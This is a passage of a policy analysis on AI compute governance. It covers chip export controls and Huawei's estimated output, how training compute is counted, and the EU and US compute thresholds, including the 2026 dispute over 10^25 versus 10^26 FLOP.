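A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, can follow every rule and still supply a forbidden buyer if it doesn't know who is behind an order. In October 2023 BIS gave foundries a list of warning signs for recognising restricted designs, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes. Huawei nevertheless obtained about $500 million of wafers from TSMC in 2024 through the company Sophgo. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei stockpiled more than 2.9 million TSMC-made dies, which supplied much of its production in 2024 and 2025.

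The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reversed the burden of proof by requiring foundries and packaging companies, since January 2025, to presume that any advanced logic chip they export is a restricted data-centre chip. JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* lists three ways to overcome this presumption. In the first, a designer with "approved" or "authorized" status attests that the chip falls below the performance limit. In the other two, either the foundry or an approved packaging company certifies the chip's transistor count.

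Designers were meant to hold authorised status only temporarily, until they were approved. After a cut-off date, a designer would keep the status for only 180 days from applying for approval, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. In April 2026 BIS moved the cut-off to the end of the year. At least one member of Congress has called on the government to enforce the rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

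A Chinese company can exploit these exemptions by setting up or hiring a designer in a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, therefore gives designers in places that need a licence for AI chips fewer ways to overcome the presumption. According to Morrison Foerster, the remaining routes depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. This blocks the simplest workaround, but a front company in a trusted country with well-hidden owners could still get through, so the control depends on how well the foundry knows its customers.

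### How much China can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. To get this figure, it added up the memory Huawei could get from each source and matched that memory to the chips that could use it.

| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated units, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled HBM, stretched by HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
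| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Adjusted for speed, these chips equal about 880,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship the equivalent of 23 million, so Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the high end of the range. These figures compare peak speeds, and Huawei's weaker software probably makes the real gap wider.

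Some of the inputs are uncertain. Epoch AI inferred the smuggling from unusual jumps in revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, and calls this part highly speculative. The figure for the 950PR, half of the total, comes from a press report of Huawei's own plans, so the total's match with a *Wall Street Journal* report of what Huawei expects to ship is only mildly reassuring. An earlier Gulf News article on Huawei's plans, *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, gave a maximum of 1.6 million dies for 2026, including inventory. At two dies per chip, that would make only about 800,000 chips. Even so, doubling or halving Huawei's output would leave it far behind Nvidia.

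SMIC's capacity is no longer the main limit. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively put its advanced production at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It estimated that a large increase in Ascend production would need at most 20,000 a month. Other Chinese designers want the same wafers and memory. Cambricon, the second-largest, aims to make 500,000 chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, but some of those could use wafers and memory that would otherwise go to Huawei.

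Epoch AI also modelled the output Huawei could sustain using only Chinese HBM. It assumed that CXMT would raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028, and that Huawei would get about two-thirds to three-quarters of that supply. Huawei would then make the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2028, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Between 2026 and 2028, Nvidia's lead in usable memory would shrink from 73-fold to 11-fold, but its lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from 2.7-fold to ninefold, so its lead in total computing power would fall only from about 200-fold to 100-fold. Measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for some inference, Huawei's 2028 output would be about 3 per cent of Nvidia's.

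Epoch AI then tried assumptions more favourable to Huawei. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could get at home, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would reach about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. If China expanded its memory factories faster than most analysts expect, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, which is still only 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia might make in 2028.

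These ratios are very good news for anyone who wants the United States to stay ahead, but they matter less for a limit on training. The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are each about half as fast as an H100. If Huawei put them all in one cluster and achieved 40 per cent utilisation, they would reach 10^26 operations in about 24 days:

10^26 FLOP ÷ (120,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.4) ≈ 2.1 × 10^6 seconds.

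At half that utilisation, it would take seven weeks. The chokepoints can hold China's total compute far below America's, but a determined Chinese government could still train a model above the best-known threshold.

### Do the controls delay self-sufficiency or speed it up?

Some argue that export controls backfire because Chinese companies that can't rely on Nvidia have to buy Chinese chips, and the money pays for better ones. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quotes analysts who expect a long halt in shipments of Nvidia's H200 to speed up the switch to Chinese chips. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that Huawei and Cambricon are set to dominate the Chinese market for AI servers. Semafor's *China demonstrates ability to overcome AI compute shortage*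 reports that Chinese chipmakers' profits rose by 2,850 per cent in the first half of 2026, and that CXMT's shares rose by 466 per cent on their stock-market debut.

Huawei's software may benefit too. Nvidia improved its CUDA software partly because leading AI companies kept finding faults in it. Epoch AI thinks the controls have worked so far, but accepts that Chinese developers could now do the same for Huawei, and might share more of what they learn because they tend to publish their models.

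The opposing case is that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency anyway. CEIAS notes that the Chinese government had given it top priority and invested heavily in it for many years, so it is wrong to credit the controls with all the progress since 2022. Epoch AI concludes that the controls have made it "far harder, slower, and more expensive" for Huawei to compete. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei moved its next training chip forward by three quarters but admitted that supply couldn't keep up with demand. Even one of the *Global Times* experts names the most advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck.

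Much of this dispute confuses two kinds of control. Blocking finished Nvidia chips gives Huawei customers, while blocking chipmaking machines and memory limits how many it can serve. A rising Chinese share of the Chinese market is therefore weak evidence of self-sufficiency, since Huawei's share would rise even if its output stayed flat. The output figures are better evidence, and they suggest that the controls will delay China at least until 2030. They also suggest that restricting finished chips while letting the inputs through would give Huawei both more customers and the means to supply them.

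The delay will probably last longer at some steps than at others. The HBM constraint should start to loosen around 2028 as CXMT expands, while the EUV constraint should hold into the 2030s. The main reason to doubt this timeline is a report, which Semafor also mentions, that a Chinese state-backed company has begun to mass-produce lithography machines. DUV machines would mostly protect SMIC against losing its foreign suppliers, but EUV machines would end the strongest chokepoint in the chain years earlier than Epoch AI expects.

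## Counting the compute of a training run

A government that knows who has the chips still has to work out how much compute went into a particular model. Developers estimate the total rather than counting each operation, using either the size of the model and its training data or the chips and how long they ran. Both estimates are simple multiplications, but deciding which operations to include is much harder.

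### From the model

For most language models,

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. As a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The backward pass, which works out how to shift each weight, takes about twice as many, so the total is six.

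Meta trained Llama 3.1, with its 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The formula leaves out some of the computation in attention, the part of the network that relates each token to the others in the same text, because that computation depends on the length of the text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission that shares its title with Heim and Koessler's paper, gives a more detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25 for Llama. The difference from the formula's result is small because only about 5 per cent of Llama's training used very long texts.

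A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so P should include only the parameters active for a given token. Counting all the parameters could overstate the compute several times over.

### From the hardware

The other formula is

C = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilisation.

Llama 3.1 took 30.84 million H100-hours. At 40 per cent utilisation, that gives

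(30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600) seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is about 16 per cent more than the first estimate, probably because the assumed utilisation of 40 per cent is slightly too high. A utilisation of 37 per cent would match the detailed count and 35 per cent would match the simple one. Both are within the 20 to 60 per cent that Erben and colleagues give as the usual range. Broken chips explain very little of the gap, since they reduced utilisation in Llama's training by only about 1 per cent.

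Larger gaps are common. Among 23 models for which both estimates were possible, Erben and colleagues found an average difference of 1.4 times. They propose that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, which for Llama would be 4.1 × 10^25. (An annex to the same study recommends the harmonic mean instead, apparently by mistake.)

The two methods are also not fully independent, because developers usually measure utilisation by comparing the tokens they process per second with the most their chips could process for a model of that size. The hardware estimate therefore depends on the parameter count too, and a false count would distort both results by the same factor. A regulator who wants an independent check needs other evidence of how heavily the chips were used.

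With the hardware method, a developer can report chips and hours without revealing its model's design. Erben and colleagues prefer this method for regulation partly for that reason, and also because it is simple and works for any training technique. But if one chip runs two jobs at once, its records don't show how much work went to each. The model formula can separate the stages of training if the developer discloses the details.

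### What 10^25 and 10^26 mean in practice

At 40 per cent utilisation, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours:

10^26 FLOP ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 × 10^11 seconds ≈ 70 million hours.

The table converts this amount and two smaller ones into time and money. It uses the rental price of $2.95 per H100-hour in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), from 28 November. The 16,384-chip cluster is the size Meta used for Llama 3.1.

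| Training compute | H100-hours | Time on 16,384 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 70,000 | 4 hours | 42 minutes | $0.2 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 7 million | 18 days | 3 days | $21 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 70 million | 6 months | 29 days | $207 million |

The rent is only a rough guide. In mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At those prices, 10^26 FLOP would cost between $192 million and $248 million. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes an unsettled market. A newer chip isn't necessarily cheaper to use. Nvidia's B200 cost $9.52 an hour in late November, so it would have to do 3.2 times as much work per hour as an H100 to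 cost the same per operation.

In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 FLOP would cost about $70 million. On the assumptions used here, that is a dollar per H100-hour. A developer that owns its chips might get close to this, but one renting at late-2026 prices could not. All these figures cover only the final training run, not the experiments before it or the researchers' salaries.

### Deciding what to count

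The formulas work for any stage of training, so a compute threshold has to specify which stages count. The EU's AI Act applies its threshold to "cumulative" compute. According to an introductory passage of the Act, this includes compute used to improve the model before release, such as in pre-training (the long first stage on huge amounts of text), generating synthetic data (training data written by a model) and fine-tuning.

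Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), developers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and should always count compute that directly updates its parameters. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Erben and colleagues suggest a narrower test, which counts compute only if it updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. Their work was part of a wider project. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, says that project informed the guidelines. But the Commission departed from it in places.

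| Compute used for | Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Count | Count |
| The model's own attempts in reinforcement learning | Probably count | Count |
| Private synthetic data | Count, including discarded samples | Leave out if other models could reuse it |
| Public synthetic data | Leave out | Leave out |
| Training the larger model used for distillation | Leave out | Leave out |
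| Failed experiments | Leave out | Leave out |
| Separately trained models joined into one | Count all of them | Depends on how the developer joins them |
| Low-precision arithmetic | Count every operation equally | Count every operation equally |

Reinforcement learning is the least settled part of the count. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter for each token, while learning from it takes six. If the developer trains on only one attempt in ten, generating the attempts takes over three times as much compute as learning from them.

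Generating training data can take far more compute than learning from it. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move in its practice games and only 10^11 to learn from it. A rule that counted only the learning would miss more than 99 per cent of the compute.

The Commission's guidelines don't mention reinforcement learning by name, although they do exclude the training of reward models, which score the model's attempts. The general rule about capabilities suggests that the attempts count. This matters more as developers use more compute in later stages of training. Erben and colleagues estimate that one round of fine-tuning for Llama 3.1 took about 1 per cent as much compute as its pre-training, whereas DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of the total compute for its reasoning model R1 after pre-training. Their evidence was limited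 because DeepSeek was the only leading developer of reasoning models to publish such details.

Distillation is probably the largest omission. A developer trains a large model and then trains a smaller one to imitate it, which can make the small model much better than one would expect from its own training compute. Neither set of rules adds the large model's training compute to the small model's total, but Erben and colleagues would count the operations the large model performs during distillation. The Commission's rule on private synthetic data would often have a similar effect.

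Leaving out failed experiments also removes a lot of compute, since developers use more for experiments than for final runs. The Commission leaves them out because people, not the model, learn from a failed experiment. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) would instead count everything a project uses except work done only to reduce risks to society. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training, because the same technique often makes a model both safer and more capable. The Commission exempts only diagnostic work such as testing, which seems wiser because it is much easier to check whether a test changed the model than why a developer trained it.

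Merged models raise a different problem. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and joins them into one mixture-of-experts model. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, giving 10^25, because joining models adds less capability than the combined compute suggests. They admit that a developer could use this rule to hide compute. The Commission counts the training behind all the weights that go into the model, which gives 10^26. (For models whose weights the developer averages together, Erben and colleagues would also add up the separate training.)

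Low-precision arithmetic represents each number with fewer bits. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Both sets of rules count every operation equally, so a developer using 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation could reach 10^26 FLOP in about half the time and for about half the rent. Counting them equally is still sensible, because Erben and colleagues report that models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well at either precision.

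### One model on both sides of a line

Take an imaginary developer that trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens. The main training takes

6 × 10^11 × (1.4 × 10^13) = 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

Some of those tokens are synthetic. To make them, the developer had a 400-billion-parameter model write 4 trillion tokens and kept the best tenth. Writing takes only the forward pass, so the cost was

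2 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^12) = 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate the synthetic data, because other models could reuse the data. The total would stay at 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold of 10^25. The Commission would include that compute, even for the nine-tenths of the samples that the developer discarded, and reach about 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Counting only the samples the developer kept would give 8.7 × 10^24, which is below it.

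Under the Commission's rule, the total would fall back to 8.4 × 10^24 if the developer published the synthetic data, even though the model would be the same. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. That is a fair practical reason, but the exclusion makes the count depend on whether the data is public, which has no effect on what the model can do. Compute is also harder to count when a developer buys private synthetic data, because the developer may not know the size of the model that generated it or how much the seller discarded.

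Even when everyone agrees on what to count, the total is uncertain. The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. If the reported total is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true total could therefore be on either side of the threshold. Both results for the imaginary model fall in that range. The margin is hard to avoid because developers have to make their first estimate before the main training run begins.

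### Modifying another company's model

The European Commission counts compute from the start of the large pre-training run, and any later training by the same developer adds to the model's total. If another company modifies the model using more than a third of the original training compute, the Commission treats that company as the provider of a new model, with its own legal duties.

A third of Llama 3.1's training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or $26 million of rented H100 time. If a company modifying a model can't find out or estimate the original training compute, it uses a third of the relevant EU threshold. For a model above 10^25 FLOP, that is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about $7 million. A company modifying a very large model may therefore face a stricter limit if the developer keeps the training compute secret than if the developer publishes it.

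The Commission uses a fraction because training on a given amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed limit would catch minor changes to large models while missing major changes to small ones. But under this rule, the same additional training can be treated differently depending on who does it. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and later trains it further with another 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, which crosses the threshold. If a different company does the further training, it has used less than a third of the original compute, so under this test it doesn't become a provider at all.

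The Commission calls the one-third fraction "indicative" and acknowledges that few modifications currently reach it. Compute is also a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. Researchers removed the safeguards from Llama 2 Chat for $200, far less than a third of the cost of training the model.

### Estimating a run from outside

Many developers no longer publish these figures, so researchers have to estimate them. In *Estimation*, the guide to its database of AI models, Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model's design and data. If those are secret, it looks for the number of chips and the length of the run, and fills gaps with typical values, such as a utilisation of 30 to 50 per cent. For example, OpenAI disclosed that its 2020 image model ImageGPT took roughly 2,500 days of work on a V100 chip. Epoch assumed 16-bit arithmetic and 30 per cent utilisation, and estimated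 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI estimates training compute from test scores. For each test, it fits a curve relating score to compute for models whose compute is public, then uses the curve to find the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score. Epoch used this method for 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but kept the results out of its main database because they were more speculative than most. The method assumes that the undisclosed model's training used compute about as efficiently as the others' did. Distilled models don't fit that assumption, so estimates for them will probably be too high.

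Epoch AI gives each entry one of three labels, and each label stands for a range that should contain the true value 90 per cent of the time.

| Label | Range around the estimate | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times lower to 3 times higher | The developer published the figure or nearly everything needed to calculate it |
| Likely | 10 times lower to 10 times higher | An important detail is missing, such as the precision of the arithmetic |
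| Speculative | 31 times lower to 31 times higher | Second-hand reports or plausible guesses |

The label reflects the least certain of three figures (compute, parameter count and dataset size), so the compute estimate is sometimes better than its label suggests. Still, the ranges are very wide for legal purposes. If a speculative estimate is 3 × 10^25, the true figure could be anywhere from about 10^24 to 9 × 10^26, a range that includes both the EU and American thresholds. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, is in this category because Epoch had only second-hand reports of its hardware and training time. Such estimates are good enough to show how fast training compute is growing and to help a regulator decide which developers to question, but they can rarely prove that a particular model has exceeded a threshold.

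## Setting a threshold: 10^26, 10^25 and what they trigger

Once a regulator can measure the compute used in a training run, it has to decide how much should bring a developer under the law. Most of the public debate is about that number, but the legal consequences of crossing it matter at least as much.

### The threshold as a filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler defend compute only as a first filter. A developer whose model crosses the threshold notifies the regulator and tests the model, and the results help determine what safeguards it needs. The threshold shows the regulator which models might do large-scale harm, and it makes developers put proper resources into finding out whether theirs would. It can also trigger a precaution, as long as the developer may drop the precaution if it proves unnecessary. They don't want compute alone to determine a model's safeguards,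 because it is a crude guide to what a model can do and an "even cruder" one to the harm it might cause.

Training compute can serve as a first filter because developers know it in advance and a compute provider can check the figure without learning how the model works. Better guides to risk, such as capability tests, come too late for this purpose, as does the number of users, which shows how widely a failure would spread.

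Heim and Koessler add that evading a threshold is largely self-defeating, because a developer who uses less compute will usually get a weaker and so less dangerous model. Distillation is an important exception, because the count leaves out the compute used to train the larger model that the smaller one learns from.

They advised regulators to count only pre-training, because fine-tuning typically added about 1 per cent to the compute and at most about 14 per cent in the cases they knew of. DeepSeek's R1 has since exceeded that, so counting later training as well, as the EU and California both do, now looks like the better choice.

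Hooker, an AI researcher, objected in 2024 that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that fixed thresholds might soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that this misjudges what thresholds are for and how existing laws use them. Their reply answers the first point well, since a filter can tolerate some false alarms if each one leads only to a round of testing. It is weaker on the second, because even a threshold meant only as a filter will miss dangerous models if they can be trained with less compute than the threshold.

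In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues make the legal version of the argument. They too want the threshold to trigger further scrutiny, and they want any law that contains one to include a way of updating it. They add that compute could matter in court even without a threshold. In tort law, which covers compensation for harm, liability often depends on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. A developer that had used an enormous amount of compute might find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected its model to be dangerous. Regulators could also consider compute when they assess threats to national security or weigh the costs and benefits of a rule.

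### Where 10^26 came from

The idea of a threshold was popular with companies before anyone settled on a number. As Pistillo and colleagues record, OpenAI suggested in May 2023 that governance of superintelligence could start from a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. Microsoft wrote that same month that a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today" for defining which models to regulate. In July, Anderljung and colleagues offered 10^26 FLOP as an example, and in October President Biden's Executive Order 14110 adopted the same number.

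The order doesn't explain the choice, but it is easy to see what the number achieved. The largest known models had probably passed 10^25 by early 2024, so the threshold was less than ten times above them. With training compute growing about fourfold a year, a tenfold increase takes

log 10 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.7 years.

The government therefore had well under two years to prepare. Because the threshold was above every existing model, no developer had to do anything about the models it already had, but nobody had seen what a model trained with that much compute could do. 10^26 was a guess about where danger might begin, and Heim and Koessler acknowledge that the risk at any given amount of compute is highly uncertain.

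The number also corresponded to a round sum of money. Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, worked out the cost in 2024. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, assumed H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent utilisation and renting for $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP would then take 34.7 million chip-hours and cost $69 million. He multiplied this by 1.5 to allow for bugs and other mishaps, which gave $104 million, and about $10 million for 10^25. (The estimate of $207 million in the previous section is higher because it assumes 16-bit arithmetic and the rental prices of late 2026.)

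Clark thought that very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, but that many companies, probably including Mistral in France, had spent more than $10 million. He predicted that the EU's 10^25 threshold would cover far more companies than the EU expected. Two years later, his company proposed the same threshold for the United States.

### Executive Order 14110 and the control on model weights

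The order's thresholds (10^26 operations for most models, 10^23 for biological ones and 10^20 operations per second for clusters) triggered only reporting requirements. Developers had to disclose planned and ongoing training and explain how they protected the model's weights from theft. They also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm, and describe what they had done about any problems it revealed. This use of thresholds is close to the filter that Heim and Koessler recommend.

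The three numbers were provisional, and the order told the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions and keep them up to date. In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have required companies to report every quarter on training runs and clusters above the thresholds, including any planned for the next six months, and to answer its follow-up questions. A new president can revoke an executive order as quickly as it was created, and President Trump revoked this one less than fifteen months after Biden signed it, while the rule was still a proposal.

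The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 made a second, much stricter federal use of 10^26. It would have required a licence to export the weights of a closed model (one whose developer doesn't publish the weights) if training the model took more than 10^26 operations. The requirement would not have depended on any test of the model. BIS abandoned this control along with the rest of the rule.

The government has since restricted particular models without using a threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington policy institute's comparison of frontier AI laws, reports that an export control directive of 12 June 2026 blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thinks the government should be able to stop a dangerous model quickly, but calls this method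 "terrible" and ad hoc. He would prefer a formal procedure that a company could challenge in court. With a threshold, developers at least know in advance that the government will be interested in them.

### The laws that followed

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold than any of the American laws. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer can contest this by arguing that its model poses no such risk, and the European Commission can designate a model trained with less compute if it does pose one. Developers of models classed as posing systemic risk must notify the Commission, evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the models and the hardware they run on.

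California's SB 1047 was the most ambitious American attempt. Its first version, in February 2024, covered models above 10^26 operations. The final version also required the compute to have cost more than $100 million, which would have exempted more models if compute became cheaper. Clark's figures, without his allowance for mishaps, put a run of exactly 10^26 FLOP at $69 million, too little to be covered. The bill also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

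SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and would have placed duties on compute providers and auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and that a law about only the largest ones could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26. His objection applies equally to SB 53, but that law requires far less of developers who cross the threshold.

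SB 53 requires developers of models above 10^26 operations to publish basic information when they release a model and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators softened the bill by cutting the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also let developers send risk assessments of models used only inside the company to the state confidentially instead of publishing them.

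New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The first version also required outside evaluation, but legislators removed that requirement after what CSIS describes as fierce opposition. California added and then removed a similar requirement.

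Illinois kept it in SB 315. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that the bill combines the other two states' transparency rules with third-party audits of whether companies follow their own safety policies. The bill passed the Illinois House unanimously, with endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic. Transformer takes those endorsements as a sign that the leading companies don't expect compliance to be onerous.

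| Instrument | Compute threshold | Further test | Main consequence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for biological data | None | Notify the government and share test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US control on model weights | 10^26 | Closed weights | Licence to export | Withdrawn |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | None, but the developer can rebut | Evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks | In force |
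| California SB 1047 | 10^26 | Compute cost over $100 million | Safety duties, including full shutdown | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the full duties | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
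| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Large developers only | As in California, plus yearly audits | Takes effect at the start of 2027; audits from 2028 |

(The CSIS comparison describes the American thresholds as floating-point operations *per second*, but they are totals.)

CSIS finds broad agreement that developers should write and publish a safety framework, and assess and reduce risks. The disagreement is about which models and harms to include. The American laws define a catastrophe as more than 50 or 100 deaths, depending on the law, or more than $1 billion in damage. The EU also includes large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights. A lower compute threshold makes more sense for those harms, because a model doesn't need to be at the frontier to manipulate people on a large scale.

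The state laws may not last. In December 2025 an executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override those it considers cumbersome. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says a federal discussion draft from June could override all three state laws on frontier developers.

### The dispute over a federal threshold

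Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations for a frontier model, counting the original training and any later substantial modification, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. A developer is covered as soon as it starts a training run above that threshold. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, large developers would have to publish a safety framework and undergo yearly independent audits. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

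The proposal for 10^25 comes from Anthropic. In the policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June, a developer is covered if it meets both of these conditions:

- It develops models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Covered developers would publish a safety framework, a report on each major new model and a general risk report every six months. They would also have to bring in an independent evaluator. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may take less compute to train over time, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make more sense.

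On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. In a statement that Mowshowitz reprints, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the bill translated the framework into legislative language. The next day David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, attacked its threshold of 10^25 in a post, writing that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

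Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* summarises his argument that the threshold is about 100 times too low to single out the leading models, which take about 10^27 FLOP to train. He argues that smaller firms and independent developers would have to pay to comply with rules meant for the frontier, which would give an advantage to the largest laboratories because they can easily afford it.

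Sacks is right about the gap, because fourfold annual growth multiplies training compute by 64 in three years. A threshold set to cover only the few largest models in late 2023 would now be far below the compute used to train the largest ones. At the rental prices of late November 2026, 10^25 FLOP costs about $21 million, which many start-ups could raise.

However, the argument as EconoTimes reports it leaves out the second condition. Anthropic's framework covers a start-up that spends $21 million on a training run only if it also has $500 million in AI revenue or a billion-dollar research budget, and an independent developer has neither. If the bill keeps that condition, as a translation of the framework should, the claim about small developers is wrong. The condition also addresses the problem Clark predicted for the EU, where crossing 10^25 alone creates the presumption.

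A better version of Sacks's objection rests on the word "eventually". Almost any company that earns $500 million from AI can afford to train a model with 10^25 FLOP, so the revenue condition mostly determines which companies are covered. AI revenue is much harder to define than compute. If a software company adds an AI assistant to a product it already sells, someone has to decide how much of the product's revenue comes from AI. A broad definition could cover many established software companies that train their own models. SB 53 avoids the question by using total revenue.

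Anthropic's approach is partway to what the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends, which is to regulate companies according to features such as their yearly spending on AI research, with much less attention to the compute used to train any one model. A low compute threshold is still useful in such a scheme because it excludes companies that earn a lot from AI without training large models. It also allows algorithms to improve further before dangerous models can be trained with less compute than the threshold. A threshold of 10^26 would probably exclude few of the companies that worry Anthropic today, but it would take much less algorithmic improvement for dangerous models to fall below it.

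More broadly, Sacks claims that Anthropic wants rules that suit large companies. In August he accused Amodei of trying to create a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, replied that licensing doesn't necessarily lead to regulatory capture and that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. This general point is fair, but it is little help in deciding where to set a threshold.

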